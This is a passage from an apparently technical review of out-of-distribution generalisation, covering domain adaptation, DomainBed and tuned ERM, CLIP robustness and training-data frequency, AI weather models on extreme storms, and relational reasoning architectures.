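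Matching feature distributions reduces the divergence term in the Ben-David bound, but it can raise λ, the combined error of the best joint predictor (unrelated to IRM's λ). In the chest X-ray example, the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH differ by 33 percentage points. If the features have identical distributions at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them must predict pneumonia equally often at both. Its error rates at the two hospitals then add up to at least 33 percentage points.

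Matching features across domains can also leave a spurious cue in place. About half the coloured digits are red in both training domains, so a representation that contains only colour matches across them. Comparing the features separately for each label would expose the problem, because colour agrees with the label more often in one domain than in the other. This variant needs labels, or guesses at them, in every domain it compares.

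Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, used the smallest group in Waterbirds and in CelebA as the target and trained on the other three groups. Adversarial matching with unlabelled target images lowered target accuracy from 48.4% to 35.8% on Waterbirds and from 35.5% to 23.5% on CelebA. CORAL raised it by 2.5 points on Waterbirds but lowered it by almost 4 on CelebA. All target images in these tests have the same label, so label rates differ sharply between source and target, and matching is a poor choice for that kind of shift.

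### The comparison with tuned ERM

By 2020, many papers had reported gains from such methods, but they used different networks, data and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared the methods under equal conditions in a test suite called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with ERM and eight specialised algorithms on seven image collections, holding out one domain at a time.

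When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each algorithm's settings on held-out images from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the new domains. CORAL did best with 67.2%, while IRM scored 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of their three ways of choosing settings. Their ERM networks also outperformed the best published results on four of the collections, which they attribute mostly to larger networks, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning.

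The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm on the coloured digits. Averaged over the three domains, each held out in turn, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when settings were chosen using validation images from the training domains. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. A model that uses colour does well on validation images from the training domains, so choosing settings on those images favours ones that leave the penalty too weak to matter. In real use, a developer usually has no labelled images from the test domain to choose settings with.

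DomainBed's natural-image networks started from weights already trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, which resemble some of the test domains. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that, on one collection of household objects, training only the last layer of such a network gave 67.9% accuracy on new domains, against 65.5% for training all of it. Much of the score evidently came from ImageNet rather than the training domains. The ranking of algorithms also changed when the networks started from weights trained without labels. Critics also dispute whether these benchmarks contain the right kinds of shift. DomainBed is therefore good evidence that the specialised methods added little on the usual tests, but weaker evidence that they can't help elsewhere.

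### Hidden common causes

One explanation for ERM's success is that the stable relation these methods look for may not exist among the measured variables. In *When Shift Happens* (2025), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues attribute this to hidden confounders, unmeasured variables that influence both the inputs and the label. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. If policies differ between states, the distribution of incomes, the rate of food-stamp use and the relation between the two can all differ too.

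Suppose y = x + 10 in a state where x stays close to 1, and y = x − 10 in a state where x stays close to 11. In each state y rises with x, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Giving the model each state's average x as an extra input solves the problem here, because y = x + 12 − 2 × (average x) fits both states. The rule also predicts y = x for a third state with an average of 6, which is right if the hidden variable follows the same pattern there.

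In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that ordinary regression, IRM and group DRO all learned the wrong direction. A regression that also received summary statistics of x for each domain learned the right one. Adding a measured proxy for the hidden variable improved its predictions further.

They also argue that, under hidden confounding, the information a prediction carries about the label equals the information the features carry within each domain, minus whatever the prediction fails to use. This can't be true in general. Suppose a hidden bit is 0 in one domain and 1 in the other, has only a slight influence on x, and the label is 1 exactly when x differs from that bit. Within a domain, x determines the label completely, but a model that sees x without knowing the domain can do little better than guess. So learning domain-specific relations helps only if the model can tell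 which relation applies.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion. Reddy and colleagues compared five methods on eight data sets about health, income and education:

| Method | Accuracy on familiar domains | Accuracy on new domains |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees trained by ERM | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Neural network trained by ERM | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% |
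| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| VREx, which penalises differences in loss between domains | 59.7% | 63.1% |

These are averages over five random choices of settings, which puts methods with a sensitive penalty at a disadvantage.

Restricting XGBoost to variables that are clearly causes of the outcome lowered its accuracy on new domains to 69.9%. Adding variables that are arguably causes raised it to 76.7%, and adding the rest, which are not considered causal, raised it only to 77.0%. For the neural network, that last step lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Most of the benefit thus came from using a less strict definition of a cause.

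It is also unclear how much hidden confounding these data contain. Reddy and colleagues infer it from shifts in all the measured distributions, but other changes could produce the same pattern. They estimate concept shift in the food-stamp data at 2.1, although information about a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed one bit.

### When the data can reveal the stable cue

Even when a stable relation exists, the training domains may be too similar to reveal it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a linear model with d features, of which k are stable. They measure the diversity of the domains by γ, which is larger when the spurious features behave more differently from one domain to another. With m domains, the number of examples needed in each grows in proportion to

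k(d − k) / (mγ²).

The total over all domains therefore doesn't depend on m, but halving γ quadruples it. If γ is zero, no amount of data is enough.

This formula assumes that each spurious feature varies in its own way across the domains. To guarantee that, a developer needs at least one more domain than there are independent spurious features, or 11 domains for ten features. Fewer can be enough when the features vary in a simpler pattern.

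Computing time may be another obstacle. Zhou and colleagues prove that some data sets contain enough information to identify the stable feature, but no algorithm can find it in a practical amount of time as the problem grows. The proof relies on the unproven assumption that a related search problem is hard, and it applies to specially constructed cases. In simulations with 20 features, four of them stable, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as an exhaustive search. But the number of combinations to search grows quickly, from 4,845 when choosing four features from 20 to about 5 × 10²⁰ when choosing 20 from 100.

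In the simulations, raising the diversity parameter γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features found from 20% to 100%. On Waterbirds, more varied training data raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68% to 84%, above the 79% that group DRO achieved on the less varied data. However, the varied data also had a much weaker link between bird and background, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from diversity.

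Zhou and colleagues suggest computing each feature's correlation with the label in every domain before choosing a method, to see how much it varies. In the coloured digits, the correlation for colour is 0.6 in one domain and 0.8 in the other, while for shape it is 0.5 in both. For images, the check has to use features that a network has already learned. If none of the correlations vary, collecting data from a source that differs more is likely to help more than changing the algorithm.

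### Gains when the shift is known and strong

Large gains are still possible when the developer has examples from the target. Kim and colleagues propose a method that needs only unlabelled target examples. It draws ten random subsets of the source data and fits a simple classifier to each. Mixtures of the ten classifiers' predictions serve as provisional labels for the target images. The final classifier learns to do well under the least favourable mixture and under small changes to the images' features.

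Kim and colleagues used a few labelled target images to choose the method's settings. Accuracy on the target data then rose from 48.4% to 87.3% on Waterbirds and from 35.5% to 85.0% on CelebA. Without the labelled images, the method reached 83.3% on Waterbirds and 76.0% on CelebA.

The Waterbirds target consists entirely of waterbirds on land, so a model that always answered "waterbird" would score 100% on it. The gain therefore doesn't show how well the method distinguishes the two kinds of bird. On the coloured digits, accuracy rose only from 0.9% to 7.5%, whereas Group DRO reached 73.1% when trained on labelled target images. Mixing classifiers probably can't help much if all of them rely on colour.

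### Choosing a method

If the developer can name and label the cue, group methods have the strongest evidence. For the chest X-rays, the groups would be the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. The NIH collection has about 1,350 films with pneumonia, close to the number of blond men in CelebA. It makes sense to try retraining the last layer first, because it needs group labels only for a small balanced set. Group DRO is worth the extra effort if the network has not kept the stable feature. Neither method protects against a cue that the developer didn't name.

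If nobody can name the cue, IRM is an option only when the cue's relation to the label differs visibly between domains. Two domains can be enough to expose a single cue, such as colour, but tuning requires a third, because holding out one of two leaves only one for training and nothing to compare it with. Matching representations is reasonable when unlabelled target data is available and each label is about as common in the target as in the source. If a hidden variable drives the shift, as state policy might with food stamps, measuring a proxy for that variable is more promising than any of these penalties.

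The developer should always give ERM the same tuning effort and compare the results on a domain that was not used to choose the settings.

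## Does broader training data solve the problem?

A developer can also broaden the training data without changing the training method. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images lose far less accuracy on unusual test sets than earlier networks did. The models may learn features from varied data that carry over to new distributions, or the training data may simply include images much like the ones in the tests. To find out which, researchers retrained the models without certain kinds of data, then tested them on those kinds. The models did much worse on them, although some of what they had learned carried over.

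### Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

Much of this research uses CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained both on 400 million captioned images so that an image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the task.

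ImageNetV2 is a second set of test photographs, collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most networks trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet's own test set. OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6 points.

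Comparing scores on the new photographs alone would be misleading, because networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on shifted photographs too. Researchers therefore fit a curve, β, that predicts a network's accuracy under the shift from its ImageNet accuracy, using many networks trained on ImageNet. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

ρ(f) = accuracy of f under the shift − β(accuracy of f on ImageNet).

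Suppose ImageNet-trained networks that score 75% on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 then has an effective robustness of 6 points.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. Random guessing is equally accurate before and after a distribution shift, so replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses can raise its effective robustness while lowering its accuracy. The measure is most useful for comparing models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

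### Why CLIP was more robust

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its make-up, the captions used in training, the texts used at test time, and the loss that compares matching and mismatched pairs. Earlier work had ruled out size, because training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

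"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, using 463,622 ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text. A CLIP model trained on the photographs with this text was about as robust as an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs with class labels, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP.

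They also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from a data set that does make CLIP robust. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without captions, then tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP, trained on the same images with all their captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Changing the text prompts at test time, or training on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's, also gave little or no robustness, which left the make-up of the data as the remaining explanation. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on varied images without paying anyone to label them.

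However, more variety is not always better. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP on six collections from different parts of the web and found that none was best on every test. Images from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while images from Reddit gave the greatest robustness on objects photographed from unusual angles.

Nguyen and colleagues then mixed 7.5 million Flickr images with 7.5 million from LAION, a collection gathered from across the web. The resulting model's effective robustness fell between that of a model trained on 15 million Flickr images and that of one trained on 15 million LAION images. Training on all 30 million images also gave effective robustness between the two. Adding a second source can therefore lower effective robustness below what the better source gives alone, even if the extra images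 raise overall accuracy.

### Removing a whole visual style

These studies show that the make-up of the data matters, but they don't show whether CLIP can handle a style missing from its data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this with renditions, its term for sketches, paintings, clip art and other images with flat or simplified textures. Renditions had been a standard test of generalisation for networks trained on ImageNet, whose images are almost all photographs, but they are common on the web.

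The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They tuned the classifiers so that about 98% of the images assigned to each group belonged there, and discarded the doubtful images. Filtering about 200 million images this way produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. The researchers also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. An earlier study had removed only the training images most similar to the test images, so renditions still made up at least 6.4% of its training data.

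They then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing fewer than a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on photographs. Most of CLIP's success on renditions therefore came from the renditions in its training data.

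Some learning did carry over between styles. The tests have hundreds of classes, so an accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Still, a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of extra photographs.

On most of the rendition tests, CLIP trained only on photographs had about 40% of the accuracy of CLIP trained on an equally large web sample. This ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap. Some later models have been trained on billions of images, though, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment if a model's developer keeps the data private.

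### How often each concept appears

Even within a familiar style, accuracy depends on how often a concept appears in the training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five collections of captioned images. They counted an image only if the concept was in both the picture and the caption. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images.

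Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples).

Each further gain of b points therefore requires ten times as many examples. If b were 10, raising accuracy on a concept from 40% to 70% would take a thousand times as many images of it.

The pattern held after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test data, and it also held in models trained entirely on synthetic images. It is still a correlation across concepts, and rare concepts may be harder for reasons other than their rarity. A wormsnake, for example, is easy to confuse with other snakes.

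Collecting more web data doesn't easily fix the shortage, because the same concepts tend to be rare in every collection. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap seemed smaller for larger models.

Rare combinations would be less of a problem if a model could assemble them from common parts. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected captioned photographs whose full set of objects never appeared together in a CLIP model's training data, though each object appeared separately. When the model had to find the photograph that matched a caption, it did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. When it had to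 choose a caption for a photograph, it did slightly worse on the new combinations.

The geometric mean of two objects' separate counts in the training data could predict how well the model handled them together. If one object appears a million times and the other only a hundred, that mean is 10,000, so the rare object lowers the predicted performance on the pair.

This is real generalisation, but the task is lenient. The right photograph only has to be among the ten best matches, and a model can often find it by checking which objects are present, without working out how they relate. When there are three or more objects, some pairs of them may also have appeared together in training.

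*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found a greater dependence on familiar combinations. The researchers generated images of ImageNet objects alongside other things and asked CLIP to name the ImageNet object. They measured how strongly two concepts are associated by their pointwise mutual information, log[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))], which is positive if the concepts appear together more often than chance would predict. CLIP's accuracy had a 0.99 correlation with this measure, with an accuracy gap of 18%. Larger CLIP models improved only a little. The two results are compatible because CLIP can often recognise objects in a new combination, but is more likely to misname them when the combination is unusual.

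### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting offers a different test, because strong storms obey the same physical laws as weak ones. A network that had learned those laws from weak storms might be able to forecast strong ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). FourCastNet predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, and feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days.

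FourCastNet normally trains on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2015. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at the centre, so Sun and colleagues removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-category scale. The removed moments made up a quarter of the data, so for comparison they made a second set by removing a random quarter while keeping all the strong storms. In two further sets, they removed strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data, 25 in all.

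The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Networks trained on the full data or the comparison set forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. Networks trained without strong storms forecast some strengthening, but the strengthening slowed sharply once the pressure neared 988 hPa. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

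In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Networks whose training data included strong storms almost always predicted pressures below 970 hPa, while networks trained without them predicted pressures above 980 hPa. People relying on the second group's forecasts would have expected a much weaker hurricane, and would have had no sign in the forecasts that they were wrong.

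The usual scores did not reveal the problem, because all these networks were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms.

The training data still included winter storms from outside the tropics, which often fall below 988 hPa, so the networks had seen low pressure before. But these storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water, so pressure and wind are related differently in each. Training on similarly low pressures was not enough to prepare the networks for a new relation between pressure and wind.

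Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast that the Pacific test storms would strengthen, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Transfer also worked for the North Atlantic. Overall, these networks did worse than those trained on the full data, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

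### Learning from other regions

A model may be able to predict a record in one place by learning from events elsewhere. In April 2024, Dubai had 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide. In the training data of three leading AI weather models, the highest 12-hour value for that area was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres, while FuXi forecast less than 33.

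In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker rain in Dubai or learned from heavier rain elsewhere. They trained it further on data in which rainfall from similar storms elsewhere never exceeded 30 millimetres in 12 hours, leaving the Dubai data unchanged. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 millimetres, while its forecast of the wind and pressure patterns remained good.

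This shows that data from other regions affects the Dubai forecast. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the researchers had removed strong cyclones but replaced heavy rain with false, lower values, which trained the model to forecast too little rain.

Training on similar events from other places is not always enough. In five of the heaviest comparable rainstorms from 2020 to 2023, more than 90 millimetres fell in 12 hours. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 millimetres, even though its training data included storms with up to 126 millimetres. This is partly because AI forecasts tend to blur small features. When the location of a rain band is uncertain, forecasting weaker rain over a larger area often gives a lower average error than forecasting heavy rain in the wrong place.

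In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested many more cases, using places where heat, cold or wind in 2018 or 2020 broke the local record for that month. Most of the AI models beat the leading European physics-based model on temperature overall, and all of them beat it on wind. On the record-breaking events, however, the physics-based model was better at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Many of these temperatures would have been ordinary in another place or month, so the models only partly transfer what they learn from one region to another.

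The models that Zhang and colleagues tested each give a single forecast, which encourages blurring. Newer AI models give a range of possible forecasts. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that one of these, FGN, predicted the location of tropical cyclones better than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. But it still underestimated peak winds. Its training data included strong cyclones, so its location forecasts are evidence of skill on rare events but not on unprecedented ones.

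### Widening the data on purpose

If a model does best on the kinds of cases in its training data, adding the kinds it will face in use should help. Augmentation does this by adding altered copies of existing examples. In the coloured digits example, recolouring every training image at random would make colour match the label only half the time. Shape would still match the label 75% of the time, so ordinary training would favour shape.

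Augmentation works when the developer knows of a change that should not affect the answer. Like the group methods, it can't help with a cue that nobody has identified. A badly chosen change also makes labels wrong. For example, turning a handwritten 6 upside down produces a 9 that is still labelled 6.

Robot developers often use randomised simulation for a similar purpose. They vary conditions such as friction and lighting between simulated runs, so that real conditions are likely to fall within the range. This helps with conditions the simulator can represent. If the simulator does not model stretching cables, varying other conditions will not prepare the robot for them.

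Synthetic examples can also break a link between a cue and an answer. Yang and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on generated images, which greatly improved its accuracy on new spurious cues but made it worse on ordinary questions. Developers who broaden a model's training data therefore need to test it on its old task as well as the new one.

If the training data contains a few strong storms, a developer can give these rare events more weight in the loss, but weighting can't help if the data contains none. Sun and colleagues suggest adding strong storms simulated with physics-based models. They are more cautious about generative AI, which has not been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond those in its own training data.

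In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use gradient descent to find small changes to a real hurricane's starting conditions that make a weather model produce a chosen extreme storm. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but their altered version turns west, as Hurricane Sandy did when it struck the United States in 2012, and its pressure falls more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They obtained similar results from four other hurricanes. Such storms could serve as training data, but they are only as realistic as the weather model is under extreme conditions.

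A small amount of real data is sometimes enough to fill a gap in the training data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained WeatherNext Cyclones on about 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and only 10 megabytes of records from nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the European physics-based ensemble and 335 for GenCast, an earlier AI model. It also predicted wind speed more accurately than a specialised American hurricane model.

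The atmospheric data is too coarse to capture a cyclone's strongest winds, but the small database records them. The database probably helped mainly by providing better measurements of familiar kinds of storm, so the result doesn't show that the model could forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

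## How can a network be built to reason over relations?

No data set can cover every arrangement of related objects, so a developer can instead build in structure that makes the network compare objects or pass information along the links between them. Such networks can apply a rule to objects absent from their training data, sometimes after training on only a handful of objects. They do well when the built-in structure suits the problem, but can fail almost completely when it doesn't.

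### Why a rule about relations carries over

Suppose a network has to decide whether two shapes are the same colour. Neither shape's colour helps by itself. With ten colours there are 100 ordered pairs, and a large enough network can memorise the answer to each. An eleventh colour adds 21 pairs with no memorised answer. If the input has a separate slot for each colour, the new colour's slot was always zero during training, so gradient descent never adjusted the weights attached to it.

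Comparing inputs avoids this problem. Suppose each hue is a point on a circle of radius 1. The inner product of two points, which multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results, is 1 if the hues are identical and smaller if they differ. A network trained on reds and blues to answer "same" when the inner product is close to 1 will also be right about greens, even though they are outside the training distribution, because two matching greens still have an inner product of 1.

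The rule still depends on the encoder, the part of the network that turns images into vectors. If the encoder gives two new colours almost the same vector, the network will wrongly classify them as the same.

### Relation networks

A relation network applies one learned function to every pair of objects. In Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, the formula is

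answer = f( Σᵢⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) ),

where o₁ to oₙ are the objects and f and g are small neural networks. The function g turns each pair into a list of numbers, and f turns the sum of those lists into an answer. Because every pair goes through the same g, whatever the network learns from one pair applies to all the others. An ordinary network that received all the objects at once would have to learn the same comparison separately for each of the n² pairs. The sum also makes the order of the objects irrelevant.

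Santoro and colleagues tested the design on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with questions such as whether any rubber object is the same size as the yellow cylinder. The relation network answered 95.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 68.5% for the best earlier model. Part of the gain over the earlier model came from better training, since the researchers' own tuned version of that model reached 76.6%. The test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, so the result shows that the network could learn relations, but not that it could apply them to new kinds of object.

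The design assumes that the answer depends on pairs. A hundred objects make 10,000 ordered pairs, but a relation among three objects would require a million ordered triples. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) points out that the amount of computation grows as nʳ for relations among r objects, and that irrelevant pairs can obscure the useful ones in the sum. This is a particular risk with photographs, where nobody has marked the objects and the network treats every grid cell as an object.

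### Passing messages along links

Often the data already records which objects are related, so comparing every pair would be wasteful. A family tree is an example of a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. A graph neural network gives each node a state, which is a list of numbers, and updates it in rounds:

new state of v = U( old state of v, Σ M(state of u, type of link from u to v) ),

where the sum covers every node u with a link to v. The learned function M computes the messages and the learned function U combines them with the old state. This procedure is called message passing.

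Suppose Rosa and Hugo are Tom's parents, Tom is Mia's parent, and we want to know how Rosa is related to Mia. Each person has a state of three numbers, which mark whether they are the person we start from, that person's child or that person's grandchild. Rosa starts with (1, 0, 0) and everyone else with (0, 0, 0). A message from parent to child carries the parent's numbers, each moved one place to the right, and each person's new state is the sum of the messages they receive.

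| Person | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Hugo | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Tom | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Mia | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

After two rounds, the 1 in Mia's third place shows that Rosa is her grandparent. Rosa's record lists her as a woman, so the network outputs "grandmother". Starting from Hugo gives Mia the same state, but his record lists him as a man, so the network outputs "grandfather". A real network would have to learn these operations from examples, but once it had, they would work for any family.

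The network sends one message per link in each round. In a tree of 1,000 people with two recorded parents each, that is 2,000 messages, compared with a million if it sent one for every ordered pair of people. This reduction assumes that the recorded links are the ones that matter. If the link from Tom to Mia is missing, no information from Rosa reaches Mia. Information also moves only one link per round, so a network with two rounds can't identify a great-grandmother.

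### Attention as comparison

The Transformer, the design behind most large language models, needs no recorded links. Its central operation, attention, compares every object with every other:

new xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · v(xⱼ), where the weights wᵢⱼ come from the inner products ⟨q(xᵢ), k(xⱼ)⟩.

Here q, k and v are learned functions, and softmax turns the inner products for each object into positive weights that add up to 1. *Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (Altabaa, Webb and colleagues, 2023) describes this as message passing in which every object sends a message to every other. This assumes little about which objects matter to each other, but the number of comparisons grows as n², so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many.

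Attention computes relations, but the messages v(xⱼ) carry the objects' own features. The output mixes the two, so later layers can learn a shortcut based on, say, the colour red instead of the fact that two colours match. Softmax can also lose information about a relation, because an object that matches all the others equally well gets the same weights as one that matches them all equally badly.

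### Passing on only the comparisons

One way to make a network reason over relations is to pass only the relations between objects to its later layers, so that those layers can't use shortcuts based on the objects' individual features. In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) call any mechanism that does this a relational bottleneck. For example, pictures of a dog, a cat and a dog give a table of comparisons in which the first and third items match. A plane, a car and a plane give the same table, so a rule learned from the animals also works for the vehicles.

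A design called CoRelNet passes this table directly to the layers that produce the answer. The Abstractor, introduced by Altabaa and colleagues, keeps the form of attention but replaces the features in each message:

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · sⱼ.

The vector sⱼ is a symbol that identifies the sender, for example as the third item in the list, without describing it. Both designs still compare all pairs, so the computation they need also grows as n².

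In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) tested an earlier bottleneck design, the ESBN, on four kinds of puzzle made from pictures of 100 written characters. In the hardest version of each, the network trained on only five characters, or two for the same-or-different puzzle, and then solved puzzles made from the rest. It scored at least 95% on all four kinds. None of the six other architectures did, although some generalised well on easier versions, where they trained on more characters. The bottleneck doesn't fully explain this result, because every network also rescaled the vectors within each puzzle, and nearly all did significantly worse without this step.

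A bottleneck can also exclude a relation that the task needs. The inner product of a and b equals that of b and a, so a network that uses the same encoder for both objects can't represent "greater than". Altabaa and colleagues put 64 random vectors in an arbitrary order and trained networks on half of the 4,096 ordered pairs. The standard CoRelNet couldn't learn the order at all, but the Abstractor and a modified CoRelNet, which both use separate encoders for the two objects, learned it. The test used new pairs of the same vectors, because a new vector's place in an arbitrary order can't be predicted.

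Separate encoders weaken the bottleneck, however, because they allow inner products to approximate any continuous function of two objects, including one that ignores the first object and returns the colour of the second. The design therefore discourages shortcuts but does not rule them out, although Webb and colleagues state that inner products guarantee that later processing depends only on relations.

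### New rules in visual puzzles

In these experiments, networks mostly applied a known rule to new objects, which is easier than applying a new rule. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test, shows a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing. The test-taker has to work out the rule that governs the rows and choose the figure that completes the grid.

*Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) introduces SimplifiedRPM, a simpler version of Raven's Progressive Matrices. It shows one complete row and asks which of two other rows follows the same rule. There are 40 rules, each applying a relation such as "constant" or "increases by one" to an attribute such as shape or size. The researchers trained four networks to classify rows by 35 of the rules and tested them on the other five. Each network's answer was the row whose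 vector was closer to the example row's vector.

All four networks did better than chance on the withheld rules. The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL) did best. It applies the same small filters to every feature across the three panels, so a filter that detects "constant size" can also detect "constant shape". A Vision Transformer, which uses attention, came second. WReN, a relation network that compares pairs of panels, did about as badly as ResNet-50, an ordinary image network.

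WReN made the most errors on arithmetic rules, where the third panel is the sum or difference of the other two. These rules are more relationally complex than pairwise ones because the network has to relate three panels at once. That may explain some of WReN's errors, but ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer also did poorly on arithmetic.

Shang and colleagues also gave 130 of the puzzles to 25 people, each of whom answered 60. People had an error rate of 27.0% and SCL 26.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. People took longer on the kinds of puzzle where SCL made more errors (rank correlation 0.90).

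The similar averages don't show that SCL reasons as people do. The network had trained on 350,000 rows, while people had three practice puzzles. People's error rates ranged from 11% to 51% across the 13 pairs of rules, and on four pairs they were close to guessing. The withheld rules were new combinations of familiar relations and attributes, which SCL's shared filters are designed to handle. The experiment is good evidence of compositional generalisation, but it did not test a relation that never appeared in training.

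### Adding symbolic rules

Neuro-symbolic hybrids combine a network with explicit rules. In some, a network turns an image or text into symbols, and an ordinary program reasons about them. Others search for a suitable program, as some grid-puzzle solvers do. A third approach carries out the rules with operations on vectors, so gradient descent can learn them.

ARLC, which Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues describe in *Towards Learning to Reason*, takes this third approach to Raven-type puzzles. It represents the number v by a vector zᵛ, made by combining a random vector z with itself v times. The combining operation, called binding and written ⊗, acts as addition:

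zᵃ ⊗ zᵇ = zᵃ⁺ᵇ.

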